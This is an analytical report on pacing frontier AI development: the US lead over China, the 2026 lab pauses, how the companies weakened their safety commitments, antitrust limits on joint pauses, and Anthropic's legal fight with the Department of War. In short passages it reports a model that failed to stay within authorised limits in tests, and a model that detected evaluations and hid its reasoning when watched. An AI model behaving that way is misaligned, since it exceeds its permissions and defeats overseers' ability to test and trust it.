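IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose by limiting its own compute. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a quarter of the 13-month lead, or 3.25 months. Halving American compute would remove one doubling. The table shows the remaining lead in months if China's compute stayed the same, first without distillation and then under two assumptions about how much distillation recovers.

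| American compute | Advantage over China | No distillation | Distillation recovers half the lead | Distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 16 times | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

The fourth column is probably more realistic than the last, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. On that assumption, the United States could give up half its compute and lose less than two months of its current lead. ChinaTalk also expects such limits to erase much of the lead but not all of it.

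A freeze would eventually reduce the lead more than a single cut would. If American compute stayed at its current level while China's doubled every year, the lead from compute would shrink by 3.25 months a year and disappear after four years. How fast China could catch up would depend on its chip supply, which is very limited for now.

On IFP's figures, if the United States stopped developing AI altogether, China could match it after about six and a half months. Passing it would take longer, because distillation can bring a follower up to the leader's level but not beyond. Without distillation, China would need 13 months of its own work to reach the level at which the United States stopped. China would therefore take between six and a half and 13 months to overtake the United States, depending on how much the copied skills helped it with new research.

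All these numbers are based on the assumption that capabilities will keep rising with compute as they have in the past. That assumption may fail if AI begins to do most AI research. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for 80,000 Hours, points out that a company that pauses for a month today lets its competitors gain about a month. If a competitor's AI could do all the research, the competitor might make several months' progress in that month and speed up further.

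Suppose the United States is six months ahead and bans the use of AI in AI research, while China uses AI to work three times as fast. China would gain two months on the United States every month and catch up after three. Without the ban, the United States would probably get this speedup first and extend its lead, since it has the better models and far more chips to run them on. A slowdown would therefore reduce the lead least if it came before either country's AI could speed up research much.

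It is hard to tell how close that point is. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, but this doesn't mean its research goes three times as fast. Distillation may also help a follower reach it sooner. MiniMax, a Chinese company that Anthropic accuses of distillation, says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training (CNAS, 2026).

China might also catch up by using its compute more efficiently. DeepSeek has found important ways to do this, but according to ChinaTalk they probably would not close the gap, because American developers can adopt them too and have the chips to run more experiments. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it does not have enough advanced chips to turn the extra power into much more AI.

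### Releasing models later

A developer can also keep training at full speed and release its models later. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company would grow as fast as before. Delaying release may not shrink the developer's real lead, since rivals would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from.

Suppose American developers release their models two months after finishing them, and China is seven months behind the public models and therefore nine months behind the best private ones. The Americans then delay releases by another six months. If China's progress did not depend on American releases, it would still be nine months behind the private models but only one month behind the public ones. If it depended on them completely, it would stay seven months behind the public models and fall 15 months behind the private ones. The real result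 would probably be somewhere in between, so the gap with the private models would stay the same or grow.

MTS Live's *America First* suggests that American companies could coordinate to release models later and keep their lead, but calls this speculation. People who looked only at public models might think that China had nearly caught up, and politicians could take this as a reason to end the delay. A delay also leaves powerful models inside companies, where they could cause accidents or attract thieves.

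Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the closest real example. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners, because it was very good at finding security flaws in software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the newer Fable 5 to the general public.

Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Public releases suggested that China was about five weeks behind Anthropic, but Anthropic had already had Mythos Preview for more than three months, and the government assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in the skills that had led Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Anthropic's caution made its lead over China look smaller, but there is no sign that it reduced the actual lead.

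### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security incident in July had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and continued to sell its older models.

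OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and four days later the model shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. OpenAI evidently remained among the leaders despite pausing for a few weeks, although it might have released Astra earlier without the pause. Rodriguez reports that outside testers had told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

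OpenAI's next two decisions went further. After another incident in September, it paused training and some other uses of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, though customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

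By late November Anthropic was alone in first place. OpenAI may have fallen behind because it had shelved its newest model, but Anthropic had also released a better one. OpenAI, Google and Meta were still ahead of every Chinese developer.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November it went further and paused pre-training and the release of new models, though it kept selling its existing ones. The delay in pre-training could not have affected the November rankings, because a model needs months of work after pre-training starts. If the delay causes Anthropic to lose its lead, the loss will show in 2027.

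The effect of these pauses on revenue is harder to judge, since both companies kept selling what they already had. The clearest figure is from Hindustan Times, which reports that Anthropic's defences against distillation may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. That loss comes from turning away some users, so it is little help in estimating what a company loses by releasing a model late.

### Rivals at home

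An American company that pauses alone is more likely to fall behind its American competitors than behind Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were level in September, so a delay of a month or two could put either behind the other. The best Chinese models were about six months behind both. Customers who wanted a better model would also probably go to another American company first. According to Rodriguez in *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

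When one American company pauses, the country loses much less ground than the company does, because the country's lead over China is the lead of whichever American company is ahead. If OpenAI paused for three months and Anthropic carried on, the United States would be about as far ahead as before. For the same reason, one company's pause does little to slow the frontier. A rule for all American developers would remove the pausing company's disadvantage against its American rivals, but the country would lose some of its lead over China.

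Many American officials do not think the country has any lead to spare. David Sacks has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. If officials would see any lead as too small, widening it will not make a slowdown more likely.

Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States stops distillation and closes the gaps in its chip controls. Anthropic would benefit from both measures, but its range is consistent with IFP's estimate of 13 months without distillation. A lead of that size could allow a much longer pause.

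But Chinese developers would then have to learn to work without American models, and some already want to. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. One reason, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, is that he thinks copying can narrow the gap but will rarely let China overtake. If other Chinese companies did the same, they might fall further behind at first, but an American slowdown would no longer slow them too.

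## Whether developers' promises hold under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their 2026 pauses case by case. Years earlier, both had promised in writing to hold back under certain conditions, and both have since weakened those promises.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI was still a small research laboratory when it published its charter in 2018. It feared that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. If a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for this commitment.

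In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise would usually reduce the danger, because one fewer team would be competing and the leader could take more precautions without losing the race. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival met the conditions. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter has no measurable test of whether a project is careful or close to AGI. A company that considers itself the most careful is unlikely to conclude that a rival deserves its help.

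In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that no longer include its promise to step aside and help a leading project, according to Euronews (2026). The old charter, including that clause, was still on its website in June. Around the time of the change, Sam Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. He was explaining OpenAI's approach to AGI in general, but his view also gives a reason to drop the clause, because helping the leading project would concentrate power in it.

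### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more exact promise in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Each level required security measures before the company trained a model at that level, and further safeguards before it released one. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

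Anthropic planned to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, so a model just below the threshold at one test could reach at most about two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next. If a model crossed the threshold before the security required for the next safety level was ready, Anthropic would stop training until it was. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

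In this version, Anthropic's rules hardly depended on what rivals did. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would then consult governments before loosening its rules.

In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote to the paragraph on how the policy could change, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would also put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. From then on, the promise depended on what rivals did, though many people still thought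 it was binding.

Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise shortly before it came due. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth safety level before training models at the third. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that it withdrew this promise in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. In May it activated its level-three safeguards and decided that level-three security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model.

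The level-three safeguards are the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. They include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did put the safeguards into use, though the claim that it developed better filters to comply with its own rules is the company's own account. It could adopt the safeguards without stopping work on new models.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

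OpenAI sets its safety rules in its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. However, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* explains that such a release could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm.

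OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done. It could then lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they were.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and Rodriguez cites it as a sign that competitive pressure has entered the companies' own rules. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI was at 80 when a rival released a dangerous model at 30. The duty to stay more protective than the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 31. The limit on overall risk might stop it at a much higher score. But the more harm people can already do with the rival's model, the less OpenAI's model adds, so a very careless rival weakens that limit too. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in its 2023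 footnote.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Since version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It hopes to follow the recommendations but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Strong protection against model theft by the most capable states, for example, is now a recommendation.

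Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, such as ones that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If it has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will, it promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors near that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, Anthropic promises to delay until it matches them.

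| Promise | What the company would do | Effect of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Stop competing with a careful project close to AGI | None, since the promise covers only careful rivals |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if its safeguards are not ready | None outside an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause if its safeguards are not ready | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release "High" capability models only with safeguards | OpenAI may lower them but must stay stricter than the rival |
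| Anthropic, 2026 | Keep existing safeguards, and sometimes delay highly capable models | Anthropic need only delay while it is clearly ahead |

In a comparison published with the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's change as a move to a lower starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless. It now starts with looser ones and will tighten them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

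Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

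The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. That ability was a threshold under the old rules, and crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic did publish a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

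### Was it a broken promise?

Critics objected in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy. One commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. He argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another thought people had chosen jobs because of the promise.

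Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically. His earlier writing on such commitments had recommended escape clauses and treated the commitments mainly as a route to regulation. He thought there was probably some truth in the claims about broken promises, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The first commenter found Karnofsky's own statements consistent and said the problem was what other employees had told him.

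The 2023 text supports the critics more than Karnofsky does. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, but it had also presented the pause as unilateral and ruled out using rivals' risks as an excuse. A reader at the time could reasonably have expected revisions to change the details, not end the commitment. Blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments. Anthropic has a stronger case with readers who started with the 2024 version, provided they read the footnote.

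Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its models added. They think it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would probably not pause. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months. The reports cover some models used only internally and explain why Anthropic went ahead.

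They still see a drawback, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused an outcry, while publishing a report that admits to a high risk probably will not. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to loosen theirs.

### How the wording changes the incentives

In the prisoner's dilemma based on Carlsmith's risks, each developer gets 45 if both hold back, and a developer that races while the other holds back gets 50. If developer A promises to hold back whatever developer B does, and B believes the promise, B will race, which is safer for B the more firmly A keeps its promise.

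An unconditional promise may still do good by setting an example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas. However, a developer gives up much less by copying a framework than by pausing because a competitor has paused.

Suppose A promises to hold back only as long as B does. As with monitoring between states, A can deter B from racing without noticing every time. If A notices half the time, racing brings B an average of 37.5 (50 if A misses it, 25 if A notices), which is less than the 45 B gets by holding back.

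False alarms are a bigger problem. A might wrongly conclude that B is racing and start racing, which leaves an honest B with 0. If this happens 10% of the time, holding back is worth 40.5 to B, and B still prefers it. At 20%, it is worth only 36, so B does better by racing. With these numbers, the arrangement fails once false alarms happen more than one time in six.

More competitors also make conditional promises weaker. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if every rival near the frontier is careful. If there are five such rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is about 59%. Anthropic must also judge their safety from outside, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies.

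An independent evaluator could catch a developer that breaks its promise and clear one that has kept it. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public Risk Report omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and are free to criticise it publicly, but they cannot stop a release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

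Evaluators also need tests that work. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that about half the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Checking that a model is safe is much harder than checking that a company has published a report or stopped a training run.

### Attempts to hold back together

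In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published a letter calling on every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead attributes this to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow.

In a 2026 essay on AI that could build its own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily stop if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to take part and agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

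In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat.

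An embedded evaluator could be much more useful than a reviewer who reads a finished report, because it might see a problem during training. Its usefulness depends on what it is allowed to see and publish, and on whether the company can dismiss it. It is unclear how far Anthropic and OpenAI had carried out their pledges by December.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could show whether a company follows its own safety rules, but this offers limited protection if the company can rewrite them.

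The clearest restraint between the accord and December was still the kind a company can decide on alone, such as Anthropic's delay of its next training run.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Amodei's second step, coordination on pace, could conflict with American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they normally condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, without considering any justification. A joint pause could look like this kind of agreement, since the companies would agree not to develop or release products.

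The legal risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead's example is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it. The other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models while researchers study the danger and find a way to reduce it. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

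If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the companies face little legal risk because they have made no agreement. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

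The law therefore makes it risky for companies to make a conditional promise believable. To do so, they need to notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who breaks the deal, all of which would help a prosecutor prove that there was an agreement. OpenAI's 2018 clause had a similar problem, because OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would presumably need a rival's consent to assist it.

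Courts may not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but companies could not count on it. Plaintiffs who successfully sued over a pause could recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

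Congress could solve the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It could also amend an existing law on joint research, which limits damages to actual losses but does not cover agreements to restrict output. Regulators could help sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The new guidelines could explain when a safety pause would get a full hearing, though they would not bind private plaintiffs. A voluntary accord with the president gives companies less protection than a law would, because it does not compel them to pause.

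### Which promises lasted

Promises have lasted best when they covered safeguards a company could maintain while still competing. Anthropic has kept its level-three protections, and version 3.0 of its safety policy commits it to keeping them whatever its rivals do. It has also kept its promise to publish each new version of the policy and list the changes, so outsiders can trace how the policy weakened.

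Promises to make a large sacrifice later did not last. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted about two years and five months, and included the broad escape clause for the last 16 months. OpenAI's clause lasted about eight years, perhaps because nobody asked OpenAI to act on it. Both companies changed the terms before their promises came due. This damages a company's reputation less than openly refusing to keep a promise, and is harder to punish.

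The promises now in force mostly depend on what rivals do, and the companies judge for themselves whether the conditions apply. One advantage of OpenAI's clause is that the company would have to announce that it was using the clause.

The evidence covers only five versions of promises from two companies, whose conduct has not followed the texts closely. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would have paused even under its old policy. Yet nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed its next training run when nothing in writing clearly required it to. At the time, it had the highest-ranked model and could keep selling its existing models. A written promise would matter more to a company that was falling behind, and no developer has yet kept a promise to pause while behind.

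## Whether suppliers and states can limit AI's military role

A developer can keep building and selling its models but refuse to let armies use them for certain purposes. The developer gives up less this way than by pausing, and in 2026 Anthropic kept two such limits even when the US government punished it for them. States have made similar promises about nuclear launches and autonomous weapons but have not agreed to let anyone check whether they keep them.

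### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of its employees signed a protest letter the next year, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

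Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and Maven became one of the American military's main targeting systems. Google gradually returned to defence work, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it deleted the list. Two senior executives justified this by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

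The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google could interpret or drop it without anyone else's consent, so employees were the main check. They forced the company to change course in 2018, but in 2024 it fired dozens of workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, began using a special version of Anthropic's Claude in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the Department to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company prohibited only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human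 decision.

At first the Department did not object to these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Department demanded the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law predated what AI had made possible. He also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

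In January 2026, a few days after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The Department later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press articles Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the Maduro capture and the contractor as Palantir. Michael said the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department he had no objection to that use of Claude.

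Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the Department's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

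The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label that officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to a single appeals court.

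### Two laws and two rulings

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
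| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress had passed the law because it feared attacks on military systems, and the Department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The government relied entirely on a four-page memo by Michael, which claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. By the time of the ruling, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

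Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin blocked the designation and the wider bans, but stressed the Department could still choose any supplier.

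The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to protect one company from a financial risk by interfering with how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran.

In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. They read "manipulate" to include any deliberate control over how a product works, so in their view Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot reach installed models, but this did not help its case, because the Department will need new versions and Anthropic will shape how each one behaves.

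Katsas and Rao agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's statements about AI safety. But they concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for what it had said. They also held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, since Anthropic later got a chance to object and did not change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deceptive or subversive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

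Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reasoning and did not reject it. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", so the two readings are compatible. The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, because Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism had caused the punishment. The majority also reads "manipulate" so broadly that the Department could use the same reasoning against any leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

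On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The two sides have not announced a settlement.

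### Who should decide how an army uses AI

Voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war but not a supplier's chief executive. A commander also needs to know before an operation what the software will do. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer facing a missile attack could hardly wait for a company to respond.

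The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the same principle. In its closing passage, which RedState reprints, the majority wrote that a constrained model might shut down during an operation and that an unconstrained one might invent targets. It held that the president and the Secretary of War have to weigh these dangers, and did not say which was worse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

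The best argument for Anthropic's position is that developers know more than their customers about how their models fail. An aircraft maker similarly states the maximum load for its planes, and doing so doesn't give it a veto over the air force. Amodei told the Department that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of the models and were not meant to second-guess military decisions.

This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it mainly feared what would happen if the model worked well. Agencies can legally buy many kinds of personal data, such as location records from phone apps. AI could combine these data into detailed profiles of millions of people, which no agency has enough analysts to do by hand. Because the law does not yet forbid this, a promise to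 use Claude only lawfully offers little protection against it.

In practice, both arguments lead the Department to buy from someone else. Neither justifies stopping a military contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to do that, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. If later models prove better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, the reliability argument will no longer hold, and Anthropic will have to defend its weapons limit on moral grounds or drop it.

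Even if the Department had accepted the two exclusions, Anthropic would have had trouble noticing a breach. It cannot see the Department's prompts, and the court found that the limits are purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Anthropic would have had to rely on an official, a contractor or a journalist to tell it. When one of its executives asked a contractor about an operation, the Department cited the question as evidence that the company was a risk.

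### Whether the work moved to competitors

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which lets the Department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI would provide the models only through the cloud, with its own safety filters and staff. After criticism, it added clearer wording on the surveillance of Americans.

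In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but the two companies' terms differ in an important way. Anthropic wanted to exclude certain uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI's limit on weapons largely follows the government's own rules. The Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every attack, and the Department can rewrite the directive. OpenAI's filters may still give it a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had, if the Department lets them run.

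Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses before Anthropic's deadline. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no veto over the government's decisions. If the report is right, Google, which had withdrawn from Maven seven years earlier, accepted weaker limits than Anthropic was defending in court.

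A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. If several developers had insisted on the same two exclusions, the Department would have had far fewer alternatives. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer's terms could raise the same antitrust problems as a joint pause.

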